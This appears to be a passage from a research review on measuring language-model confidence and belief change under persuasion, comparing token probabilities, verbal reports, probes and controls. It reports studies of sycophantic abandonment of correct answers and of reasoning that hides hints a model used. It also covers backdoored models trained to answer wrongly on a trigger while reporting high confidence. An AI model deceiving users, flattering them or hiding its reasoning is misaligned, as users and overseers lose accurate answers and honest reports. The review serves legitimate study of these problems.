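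Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested a remedy that psychologists use with people who have a reason to fake. Instead of rating statements one at a time, the respondent says which of two equally desirable statements is more accurate. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered a personality questionnaire as 50 invented characters, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. When the models rated single statements, the instruction to impress significantly improved the impression they made in all 45 comparisons (five traits for each of nine models). When they chose between paired statements, it did so in only four of the 45.

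The paired format recovered the characters' intended personalities somewhat less well, perhaps partly because it yielded half as many answers. The experiment also measures how far models can slant their answers when told to, which may differ from how far they slant them unprompted. Still, the format would be easy to adapt to studies of persuasion. Researchers could ask a model which of two equally respectable claims it finds more plausible, before and after it reads an argument for one of them.

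### The wording of the question

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree regardless of content. By one estimate, the effect is about 10% in people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for the same tendency, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Braun asked each question with a neutral wording, which offered two labels such as "valid" and "void", and with several others. The other wordings asked whether the first label was correct, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed with it.

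In English, the models showed the opposite tendency. When GPT-4o was given both labels, it chose the first on 2,129 of 3,394 questions, but when asked whether the first was correct, it answered yes only 1,249 times. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The five models in Braun's study appear to have leaned against whichever option the question named. Braun concludes instead that models are biased towards the word "no", whatever it means in context, but his counts seem to fit that description less well. All five models accepted the first label less often under every other English wording than when they saw both labels, even when accepting it meant saying "no". For example, if GPT-4o had stuck to its neutral choices, it would have answered "no" 2,129 times when asked whether it *disagreed* with the first label, but it did so 1,476 times. Some models may also have had trouble with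 the negation. Llama 3.1 8B said yes 2,003 times when asked whether the first label was correct and 2,004 times when asked whether it disagreed with it.

Rewording a question between measurements can produce what looks like a change in belief. A study that asks "Are elves immortal?" before an argument and "Do you agree that elves are mortal?" after it could record a shift that the argument didn't cause. It is safer to offer both options and use the same wording both times.

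### Confidence in round numbers

Models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 use few of the available numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that each of six models used only 15 to 28 different numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B most often reported 95. The scores still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well.

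Rounded reports are much less suited to measuring small changes than large ones. A message that lowers a model's probability from 0.97 to 0.93 may leave its report at 95%, while a slightly stronger message may lower the report to 90%, a fall of about 0.75 in log-odds. A report of 100% is worse because its log-odds are infinite, so we can't calculate the size of a change from it. A model that starts at 100% can also only move down, so random variation alone will look like an average loss of confidence. This is another reason to include a neutral message as a control.

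### Does the report depend on the role?

A model's instructions can also affect its reports. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models to give either a correct answer or a false one to each question. With each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be correct ("belief") and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged ("commitment"). For false answers written on instruction, average belief was only 0.05 to 0.12.

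These low ratings might result from the instruction itself, since a model told to write something false can infer that what it wrote is false. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed the finished answer to the same model in a fresh context, with the original question but without the instruction or the earlier ratings. On one set of questions, two of the models gave almost the same belief ratings as before, at 0.050 to 0.054. On the other two sets, removing the instruction typically raised the ratings, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27. The instruction therefore affected the ratings but wasn't the main reason they were low. However, a model can judge an answer just by reading it, so the test doesn't show that the model already disbelieved the answer while writing it.

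The commitment ratings were easier to change. When Asad and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to sound as certain as possible, its commitment to false answers on one set rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief in them stayed below 0.1. A researcher who only asks "How confident are you?" can't be sure whether the model is rating its belief or its commitment.

### Asking can change the answer

Asking a model for a confidence score can itself affect the conversation. Huang and colleagues ran persuasive conversations with and without asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 5. They measured resistance as the share of questions on which the arguments did not move the model from a correct answer to a wrong one. They expected asking for scores to increase resistance, because people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold it more firmly.

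Average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell by an average of 18.7 percentage points. With the standard persuasive messages, Qwen2.5 7B's resistance on questions about hateful remarks fell from 61.1% to 4.9%. But two of the weaker models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, often became more resistant. On general knowledge questions, Mistral's resistance to the standard messages rose by 36.3 points.

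Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for scores may bring out uncertainty that would otherwise stay hidden, that the scores may have little connection to anything stable inside the model, or that producing them may interfere with keeping to an answer. The second suggestion could explain why the scores didn't help but not why they did harm, and none of the three obviously explains why some models improved. Asking for scores also changes the text that the model processes at every turn, so after a 5 and then a 4, a 3 may be a natural continuation. Asking models for an unrelated number in a separate condition would help distinguish these explanations. The study included none of the leading models, so the effect may be different in them.

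Researchers can largely avoid this problem by leaving the request for a score and the reply out of the later conversation, as Huang and colleagues did with their separate yes-or-no check. The score then can't influence the rest of the conversation, though it may still be inaccurate.

### What models say about following a majority

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether others influenced it. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) placed a model in a group with six simulated agents, which all gave the same answer before the model responded. They collected 514 cases in which the model changed the answer it had given alone and they attributed the change to the group. In each case, they asked the model why it had chosen its answer, what it thought of the others' answers and what it would choose if asked again.

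| | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 254 | 260 |
| Admitted the influence | 160 | 7 |
| Would change its answer | 151 | 32 |

The figures can't establish that Llama is honest or that Qwen is deluded. Some of the cases came from a condition in which the other agents had been wrong in earlier rounds but were right in the last one, and the model rejected their correct answer. A model that denied following the majority in those cases was telling the truth. They probably don't account for all of Qwen's denials, since they came from only one of the four group conditions.

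Llama's admissions are also doubtful, because asking a model why it chose an answer and then what it thinks of everyone else's hints at the explanation the researcher has in mind. Llama said it would change its answer in 129 of the 160 cases where it admitted the influence and in only 22 of the 94 where it denied it. This could happen if Llama recognised its mistake, but also if it took the questions as a complaint and gave way again. To test the admissions, Weng and colleagues would need to ask the same questions about answers the group hadn't changed. If Llama admitted to influence just as often for those answers, its admissions would be worthless as evidence.

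A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers put hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

### The case for asking

The most practical advantage of reports is that they work even with closed models, whose developers can restrict access to token probabilities. OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Reports also suit models that reason before they answer, because the researcher can ask for a report after the reasoning, however long it is.

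Reports also cover questions with no fixed list of answers. Hu and Levy recommend prompting for open-ended responses and for questions that are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities. In a study of persuasion, a researcher might ask the model which part of an argument was convincing, or what evidence would reverse the change in belief. The model's answer may be wrong, but it can suggest an experiment, such as removing that part of the argument and running the conversation again.

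Asking may also work better as models improve. In Song and colleagues' grammar test, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, while larger ones did better when asked. Asad and colleagues found that low reported belief helped identify misleading answers that nobody had requested. For two of their models, it did so with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88, better than average token probability. Smolin and Wilder's finding that stated probabilities predict a model's other judgements and bets also suggests that asking can be informative.

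Models trained to give false answers can report high confidence in them. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer questions wrongly whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be correct. This is a serious problem for anyone using the reports to catch errors. It is less clearly a failure to measure belief, since the training may have changed what the models treat as true.

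Reports also matter because people act on them. Asad and colleagues showed readers pairs of misleading answers to the same prompt, without the models' ratings. In 78% of the comparisons, readers said they would be more likely to follow the answer to which the model had reported higher commitment. A user who asks a chatbot about a medicine sees its answer and how sure it sounds, but not the log-odds. Researchers who want to know how an argument changed the advice users receive therefore have to measure what the model writes.

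## What happens when probabilities and reports are compared on the same questions?

Token probabilities and reported confidence are distorted in different ways, but both could still be imperfect measures of the same belief. One way to check is to compare them on the same questions. If they measure the same belief, a model should report high confidence in answers to which it assigns high probability, and a message that raises one measure should usually raise the other.

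Models only weakly meet the first of these expectations. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared reported confidence with confidence calculated from logits in 30 models on eight classification tasks. Across questions, the two were only weakly associated on average, but the association was stronger on easier questions and with stronger base models. Instruction-tuned models often reported higher confidence, and their reports were worse calibrated. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that token probabilities were the best calibrated measure on multiple-choice questions, and that confidence expressed in hedging words was better calibrated than confidence stated as a number.

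Noise alone could produce a weak association, so these results don't show what the reports measure. Two other studies from 2026 are more informative. One looks for something that reports predict better than they predict correctness, and the other varies the user's message and records which measures change.

### Will the model stand by its answer?

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, adapted a test of confidence in animals. A rodent chooses left or right according to which of two odours is stronger, then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to start a new trial. Its willingness to wait indicates how sure it was. For a language model, the test has three steps, each with its own prompt:

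1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a single digit. Kumaran records the probability of the chosen option, after rescaling the logits to calibrate it on other questions.
2. The model sees the question and its answer, and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. It uses either ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or a number from 0 to 100.
3. The model sees the question and its answer again, and decides whether to commit to the answer, which would then go to a user, or abstain. The first two prompts don't mention this decision.

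The main experiments used four models that answered without reasoning first. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions to which Kumaran added four answer options each, and from the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The third prompt urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option. With this prompt, GPT-4o withheld 72% of its SimpleQA answers, including 65% of the correct ones. When the warning was removed, it withheld only 35%, and the main results still held.

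For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated a decision-truth gap:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The first term measures how well the confidence scores separate the answers the model stood by from those it withheld, and the second measures how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The table gives both for SimpleQA, using the labelled reports.

| Model | Report: correctness | Report: abstention | Probability: correctness | Probability: abstention |
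|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Across the eight combinations of model and question set, the gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 for labelled reports, from −0.05 to +0.25 for numerical reports, and from −0.06 to +0.14 for calibrated token probabilities. Only two of the eight gaps for token probabilities were above 0.05. Kumaran concludes that reported confidence is better understood as a sign of how ready the model is to commit to its answer than as an estimate of whether the answer is right.

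In six of the eight combinations, however, the token probabilities predicted abstention about as well as the labelled reports did, to within 0.03. The gaps differ mostly because the reports predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities. Someone who only wants to predict which answers a model will withhold could often use either measure.

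The reports may also have an unfair advantage in predicting abstention. The second and third prompts are nearly identical until their final instructions, and both show the model its own answer and ask it to judge that answer. The token probabilities come from a different kind of prompt, in which the model is still choosing an answer. Some of the agreement between reports and decisions may therefore come from the shared method, which is what Campbell and Fiske's test is meant to detect. It would help to know whether reports also predict behaviour measured in less similar ways. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), models often bet against their stated confidence, and failed to use a search tool when it was low.

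### Could a threshold explain the gap?

Suppose a forecaster takes an umbrella whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 50%. Her estimate predicts perfectly whether she takes it, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts whether it rains with an AUROC of, say, 0.8. The decision-truth gap is then 0.2, even though she estimates only the chance of rain.

A model could work the same way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which Kumaran also led, a Gemma model's abstentions fitted a soft threshold. It mostly answered when its confidence was above about 39% and mostly abstained below that.

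Kumaran accepts that a threshold could produce the gap, and sets out two accounts to test. In both, the model commits when its confidence is high enough:

Account 1: report = evidence that the answer is correct + noise

Account 2: report = evidence that the answer is correct + a separate readiness to commit

To distinguish them, he uses the calibrated token probability as a stand-in for the evidence and removes whatever the report shares with it:

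report = a + b × (calibrated token probability) + remainder

He argues that under the first account the remainder is noise and should predict nothing, whereas under the second it should predict the decision but not correctness. The results fit the second account. The remainder of the labelled reports had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. When he instead removed from the token probabilities what they shared with the reports, the remainder still predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69). The size of the effect varied a lot. On SimpleQA, the remainder of the reports kept about 90% of their power to predict abstention in Gemma 4 but only 17% in GPT-4o.

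This test rules out only noise that affects the report but not the decision. In the first account, the model applies its threshold to the noisy report, so noise that pushes the report over the threshold also changes the decision. The remainder would then predict abstention even though it is only noise.

The remaining possibility is that the report and the decision share errors. For example, a model that overrates its knowledge of famous people would report high confidence in its answers about them and commit to those answers, without being right any more often. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, as Kumaran found, even though the model would still be estimating correctness, if badly. Kumaran partly grants this. He writes that a subjective estimate need not be accurate to count as confidence, and he doesn't claim that the reports are something other than confidence.

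Kumaran gives extra weight to the cases in which the remainder predicted correctness worse than chance, because additional evidence about the truth could not cause that. Some of these reversals may come from the calculation itself. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave a numerical confidence of 100 in more than 98% of its valid reports. Subtracting a small multiple of the token probability from reports that are nearly all 100 leaves a remainder that ranks the answers in reverse order of token probability, and its AUROC for correctness was 0.215. Labelled reports that cluster at the top of the scale could have a milder form of the same problem.

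The gap also appeared in four reasoning models, where it was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. However, the reports predicted correctness better than the token probabilities in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could measure both. He had to read most of these probabilities near the end of the reasoning or just after it, when a model has often settled on an answer. The finding that token probabilities predict correctness better than reports therefore applies mainly to models that answer immediately.

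### Steering the decision

Kumaran also looked for the source of the reports inside the two Gemma models. An earlier paper of his, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), had found that changing a model's activity at the point where it produces its answer did not change the confidence it later reported. The reported confidence depended instead on activity just after the answer. This suggests that a model reports its confidence by assessing the question and answer together, rather than by looking up the probability with which it chose the answer.

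In Gemma 4, he recorded the activity at that later point, before the model had seen the prompt about abstaining, and trained two probes on it. One predicted whether the answer was correct (AUROC 0.66), and the other whether the model would later abstain (AUROC 0.94). The probes relied on almost perpendicular directions in the model's activity. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report a similar separation between accuracy and reported confidence in a small Qwen model.

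The gap between 0.94 and 0.66 is less surprising than it looks, because almost any internal signal should predict a model's own choices better than it predicts the truth. Gemma 4 ran at a temperature of 0, so the prompt determines its decision, and the model had already processed most of what that prompt would contain. Whether an answer is correct also depends on facts the model may never have learned.

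Steering provides causal evidence. Kumaran computed a "report direction" by taking Gemma 4's average activity on the 100 answers with the highest reported confidence and subtracting its average on the 100 with the lowest. He computed a "probability direction" in the same way from the token probabilities. He then removed the part each direction shared with the other and added what was left to Gemma 4's activity just before it decided.

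Steering the model towards low confidence along the report-only direction made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already abstained on only 15% of questions. So something in the model's activity is tied to its reports but separate from its token probabilities, and it affects the model's behaviour. But steering along the probability-only direction also changed abstention, which suggests that the decision to abstain depends on both. The paper reports no comparison with random directions of the same size, and Kumaran did not attempt the test in Gemma 3, whose two directions were too similar to separate.

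### What the user does and what the user supplies

Nobody tried to change the models' minds in these experiments, so the results can't show how the measures respond to an argument. Tran tested this in *Not One Belief* by having models answer short trivia questions in their own words and then sending them a follow-up message. He separately varied what the user did in the message (ask again, agree or object) and which answer the user supplied, if any (the correct one or a plausible wrong one).

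The main results come from testing Qwen2.5 7B on 200 TriviaQA questions. Its first answers were correct on 119 and wrong on 81.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agreement and request to answer again | 2 | 8 |
| Objection with no alternative | 12 | 71 |
| Correct answer, stated plainly | 57 | 10 |
| Objection with the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
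| Wrong answer, stated plainly | 1 | 77 |
| Objection with a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

Tran concludes that the supplied answer changes the model's answer and that the user's stance does not. This holds for errors, which the model rarely corrected unless the user supplied the correct answer. The same was true of the other models he tested, where supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. The conclusion doesn't hold for correct answers, since the model lost 71 of its 119 after the user objected without offering another answer. Objecting also seems to have changed the effect of a supplied answer. A wrong answer did much less damage when it came with an objection than when the user simply stated it, and it isn't clear why.

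The request to answer again also told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which presumably helped keep the answers stable. When the message was only "Again, briefly.", the model corrected 4 wrong answers and changed 12 correct answers to wrong ones.

Text from real documents had a similar effect. Tran took the errors that remained after a request to answer again and showed four models one sentence from documents about each question. The models corrected 67–76% of these errors when the sentence contained the correct answer and 2–12% when it did not. A sentence containing the answer is usually also better evidence, so this difference doesn't show that the models were merely copying.

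### Four signals from the same dialogues

Tran took four measures of confidence before and after the follow-up, each applied to the model's latest answer:

- verbalised confidence, which the model wrote next to its answer
- the sequence likelihood of the answer
- P(True), the probability the model put on "true" when asked whether its answer was true
- a frozen probe, which he trained to separate correct first answers from incorrect ones by the model's internal activity, and then left unchanged for the rest of the dialogue

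All four run from 0 to 1. The table shows their average changes in Qwen2.5 7B.

| Follow-up message | Verbalised confidence | Likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agreement and request to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objection with a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objection with the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

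The first row is the easiest to interpret, because the user offered no evidence and the model mostly kept its answers. A researcher using verbalised confidence would find that the request made the model less sure. One using likelihood would find that it made the model surer, and one using P(True) would find no effect.

The rise in likelihood probably reflects the model's fluency in repeating itself more than its belief. The fall in verbalised confidence was less uniform than the average suggests. In a pilot run, likelihood rose without a rise in verbalised confidence on 172 of 200 questions, but verbalised confidence fell on only 51 of those.

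P(True) behaved very differently when the user objected and supplied a wrong answer. On the 30 questions where the model gave up a correct answer, P(True) fell by an average of 0.845. Since a probability can't exceed 1, it must have averaged 0.155 or less afterwards. So the model wrote the wrong answer but, when asked, gave it a low probability of being true. We would expect this from compliance, and neither the stated answer nor its likelihood would have revealed it.

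Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. When the user supplied the correct answer, the average P(True) hardly moved, but it rose by 0.15 where the model corrected an error and fell by 0.41 where its answer went from correct to incorrect. Tran attributes most of the latter cases to the program that marked the answers. After the same message, verbalised confidence fell by 0.15, while accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%.

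### Which measure still picks out the correct answers?

The ranking of the measures also changed after persuasion. Tran calculated how well each measure separated correct from incorrect answers before and after an objection that proposed a wrong answer, using the 195 dialogues in which the model gave a readable confidence both times.

| Measure | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 |
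| Likelihood | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Frozen probe, on questions outside its training | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Before the user objected, likelihood predicted very well which answers were right, while verbalised confidence was close to chance. After the objection, verbalised confidence was the better predictor. Likelihood has a weakness here because the user has just put a wrong answer into the conversation, and the model may copy it. A copied answer can have a high likelihood even if the model doubts it.

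It is less clear why verbalised confidence improved. The model may have reported especially low confidence in answers it had taken from the user, which would fit the fall in P(True), but Tran didn't test this. Its reports were also unusually underconfident throughout, averaging 0.28 before the objection, when 59% of the answers were right, and 0.10 afterwards, when 44% were.

These reports also look better on expected calibration error, a common measure of the average difference between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into groups by confidence. The error for verbalised confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, but the reports had not become more accurate in any useful sense and were still about 0.3 too low on average. The error for likelihood rose from 0.23 to 0.41.

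The result for verbalised confidence also needs replication. Zhang and colleagues tried to persuade the same model on questions from the same dataset, and found that the calibration error of its verbalised confidence rose from 0.44 to 0.58. The error of its likelihood also rose, from 0.24 to 0.33, which agrees with Tran. The two studies used different persuasive messages and may have asked for confidence differently. Reports seem sensitive to such choices, so it would be unwise to conclude that they generally become more informative after persuasion.

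### A probe for persistence

The frozen probe began as a detector of correct answers, but its score rose when Qwen2.5 7B repeated a wrong one. After a request to answer again, the score was higher on 79 of the 80 distinct questions that the model got wrong both times. It also rose when the model switched to the correct answer. Tran therefore calls the probe a "persistence readout", meaning that it tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth.

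Most of his probe results come from questions that he had also used to train the probe. The probe had learned to separate right from wrong first answers perfectly, so the wrong ones started with low scores that were almost certain to rise. To correct for this, he retrained the probe on some questions and tested it on others. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average rise on repeated errors shrank only from 0.38 to 0.32. In Llama 3 8B, the rise was 0.20. In Qwen2 7B, it was too small to distinguish from zero, and in Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, the score fell.

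Even in Qwen2.5 7B, persistence is not commitment in Kumaran's sense. When Tran invited the model to abstain if it wasn't confident, it abstained on 62% of the correct answers it had just repeated and 94% of the wrong ones, even though the probe's reading had risen on nearly all of those wrong answers. The model had repeated them partly because Tran had asked for an answer.

### How far the results generalise

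Most of Tran's models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and none is close to the current frontier. Much of the study is also exploratory, including the account of four separate signals, which he developed after seeing the data. He registered two predictions before generating any dialogues. He predicted that verbalised confidence would rise after misleading persuasion while the probe's estimate would not, but verbalised confidence fell. He also predicted that the probe would predict correctness after persuasion better than verbalised confidence would. It did so by 0.06, which was too little to meet his criteria or rule out chance, and he calls the result inconclusive. Two later preregistered experiments on repairing errors mostly supported his claim that a model rarely corrects an error it has repeated unless someone supplies the answer.

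The measures also disagree in other models, but not in the same pattern as in Qwen2.5 7B. None of the other families showed a consistent fall in verbalised confidence, and in Phi-4 it rose after all four messages. In four other models, likelihood still rose after a request to answer again, except in Mistral. P(True) hardly changed, but the probe's average fell in three of the four.

### One belief or several?

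The two studies show that the measures are not interchangeable, but they don't rule out a single underlying confidence that all of them estimate. Tran argues that two measures can't both be estimates of a single underlying confidence if they respond to different messages and disagree about the same dialogue. That is too strong. A thermometer in the sun and one in the shade will disagree, and a passing cloud will change only the first, but both estimate the air temperature. Their disagreement shows that something else is affecting at least one of them.

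A control removes part of the disagreement. The request to answer again shows how each measure responds to an extra turn that contains no evidence. We can subtract its effect from that of the objection with a wrong answer:

| | Verbalised confidence | Likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection with a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Request to answer again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
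| Difference | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.27 |

All four measures now show that the objection lowered the model's confidence in its latest answer, though by very different amounts. This calculation uses only one model's averages, so it is limited evidence, but it suggests that some of the differences between the measures come from how a longer conversation affects each one.

The numbers don't show what happened to the model's original view, because each measure tracks the model's latest answer. Measuring that would require calculating firmness and push from the likelihoods of the original answer and the user's alternative at both turns.

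Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probabilities predict its bets, which is evidence that both reflect a single belief. This is compatible with Kumaran's result, because Smolin and Wilder did not test the token probability of an answer, the measure that Kumaran found to be different. The pattern also appeared mainly in models more capable than those Tran tested.

Verbalised confidence may not be a single measure either. In Kumaran's data, Qwen3's labelled and numerical confidence reports on SimpleQA correlated at only 0.36, although both rated the same answers. Its numerical reports correlated at 0.51 with its token probabilities. In Gemma 3 on MMLU-Pro, the two kinds of report were practically unrelated. Researchers who find a change in "confidence" after an argument therefore have to specify the report format as well as the measure, because a change in one format is weak evidence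 that the other would have changed too.

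## How can a real update be told apart from going along with the speaker?

When a message lowers a model's log-odds for an answer by two, the cause could be a sound argument or a trained habit of agreeing with users, and the drop alone doesn't show which. Comparing two messages is fairer when the model held the answers equally firmly, but this doesn't separate the two explanations either.

Pressure that contains no argument can move a model's answer probabilities close to their limits, making the model look thoroughly convinced. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) questioned six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and measured probabilities at the answer slot before and after inserting six lines that named a wrong answer. When a model gave up a correct answer, the suggested answer's probability rose by an average of 0.79 from an average of 0.06. The answer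 the model switched to ended with an average probability of 0.92.

To find the cause of a shift, researchers rerun the conversation with one thing changed and check whether the shift remains. Each control rules out only some of the possible explanations.

### Removing the speaker

Hu and Qu varied who gave the answer in the six lines, from a panel of expert professors to no speaker. In the version without a speaker, the model read "The answer is B." six times. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the models changed, across seven question sets.

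| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six lines naming an option that doesn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines naming a wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same from named, chatty peers | 66.8% |
| The same from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

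Asking again and adding irrelevant text changed few answers, so neither can explain the large effects. The effect also appeared in the version without a speaker, so models don't need somebody to conform to. A study that tested only the expert panel would have reported 79.4% conformity, although most of it didn't depend on the experts.

In a smaller test on two of the models, Hu and Qu kept the six lines identical and added a clause giving their source. The models abandoned 85–99% of their correct answers when the source was a person, a database, an expert or a retrieved reference, and 52% when it was an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a repeated answer as evidence. Most of the effect would then be what Deutsch and Gerard call informational influence.

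This explains the order of the sources better than the size of the effects. A random string is not evidence, so 52% is far too high. When all six lines gave the *correct* answer and named no speaker, the models still abandoned correct answers 25.7% of the time, more than twice as often as when the prompt only asked them to double-check. Neither evidence nor social pressure explains that result. Some of the 66.5% is probably due to an odd block of text disrupting small models. The control also can't rule out the user's influence completely, since a model could read the unattributed lines as the user's opinion.

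### The same belief from someone else

Another approach is to keep the opinion the same and change who holds it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models how probable an outcome was on uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation would end, whether an action in a story was moral, or whether people in a given country would find a behaviour acceptable. Each question came in three versions. One gave no opinion, one said that a named person believed in the outcome, and one said "I believe" in place of the named person. If models treat a human opinion only as weak evidence, it shouldn't matter much whether the opinion is the user's or a stranger's.

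The table shows how far the model's stated probability moved towards the opinion, in log-odds.

| Model | Shift for a third party's belief | Extra shift when the belief is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The two small Llama models did not shift when the opinion came from a third party but shifted a lot when it came from the user, which is hard to explain as a response to evidence. For GPT-4o-mini, a third party's opinion was enough to produce about four-fifths of the total shift. That total, 0.40, would take a probability from 50% to 60%, and a study without the third-party version would have counted all of it as sycophancy.

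The extra shift could overstate sycophancy, because a user may know more about the case than a random named person. Giving the user's opinion some extra weight could then be reasonable. The shift could also understate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues suspect that mentioning only one outside opinion hints at what the user thinks. If so, the third-party version already contains some sycophancy.

A score based on a difference can also improve because the shift being subtracted has grown. Atwell and colleagues retrained Llama 3.2 1B on those of its own estimates that best obeyed the laws of probability. The extra shift for the user, compared with a third party, fell from 1.16 to 0.12. But the shift for a third party rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the user could still move the model by 0.78 in total. When the researchers sampled five estimates per question, the total shift for the user rose with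 this training, from 0.51 to 0.77.

These models are mostly small. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two newer models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5), using questions that the models answered correctly on their own. They attached the same wrong answer to different sources. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, so hearing the answer from the user had some effect. But they followed an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool far more often than the user. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. A model that changed its answers only to please the user would not favour other sources over the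 user or respond to their stated accuracy.

### Public and private answers

The simplest way to give a model something like a private questionnaire is to keep the message in the text and state in the prompt who will see the reply.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models that they were in a 20-person meeting to choose between displaying a banana and an apple. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit, then reported that several colleagues preferred the other. In one version the ballot was secret, and in the other everyone would see each person's vote. The colleagues' opinions were the same in both versions, so any difference in how the models voted can't come from information about the fruit in those opinions.

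Four of the six models voted with their colleagues more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot, but conformed much more when it was also told that the vote would count in its performance review. Most models also conformed more when told that they would keep working with these colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B didn't react to any of these changes, or to being told that its colleagues had inspected the room's walls and lighting.

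The experiment rules out information as an explanation, but it doesn't involve a belief. The model's preference for apples came only from a line in the prompt. A model trained on a lot of text about office life can predict that an employee will vote with the team when a performance review depends on it, so it may only be continuing the story.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) has the same problem on a larger scale. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 copies of a model discussed a policy such as a return to the office. Sixteen of them were told in the prompt that they privately opposed it, and they confirmed that view when asked with a promise that nobody else would see the reply. In the discussion, between 64% and 94% of the 16, depending on the model, made statements that were scored as neutral or supportive using a keyword count. They had also been told that they wanted to fit in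 and that most people agreed with the policy. When both statements were removed, the range was still 52–92%.

These figures show a gap between private and public answers, but the private question came before the discussion and in a separate context. An agent that changed its view during the discussion would look the same as one that kept its view but hid it. To tell them apart, YS would have had to ask the agent the private question again after the discussion, with the discussion still in its context.

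Shapira and colleagues ran a version of the private test on factual questions, where models have knowledge of their own. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's mistaken belief shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This is evidence against the idea that models know the right answer and hide it specifically from the user. The researchers separately checked that the models understood who would see the reply and used that fact when it was relevant.

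I would be wrong, though, to read the null result as proof of acceptance.

In both conditions, the prompt stated that only factual correctness would count towards the models' score, which removes much of the reason to flatter. And a model that learned in training to agree with users may do so whether or not anyone is watching.

### The change-of-mind experiment

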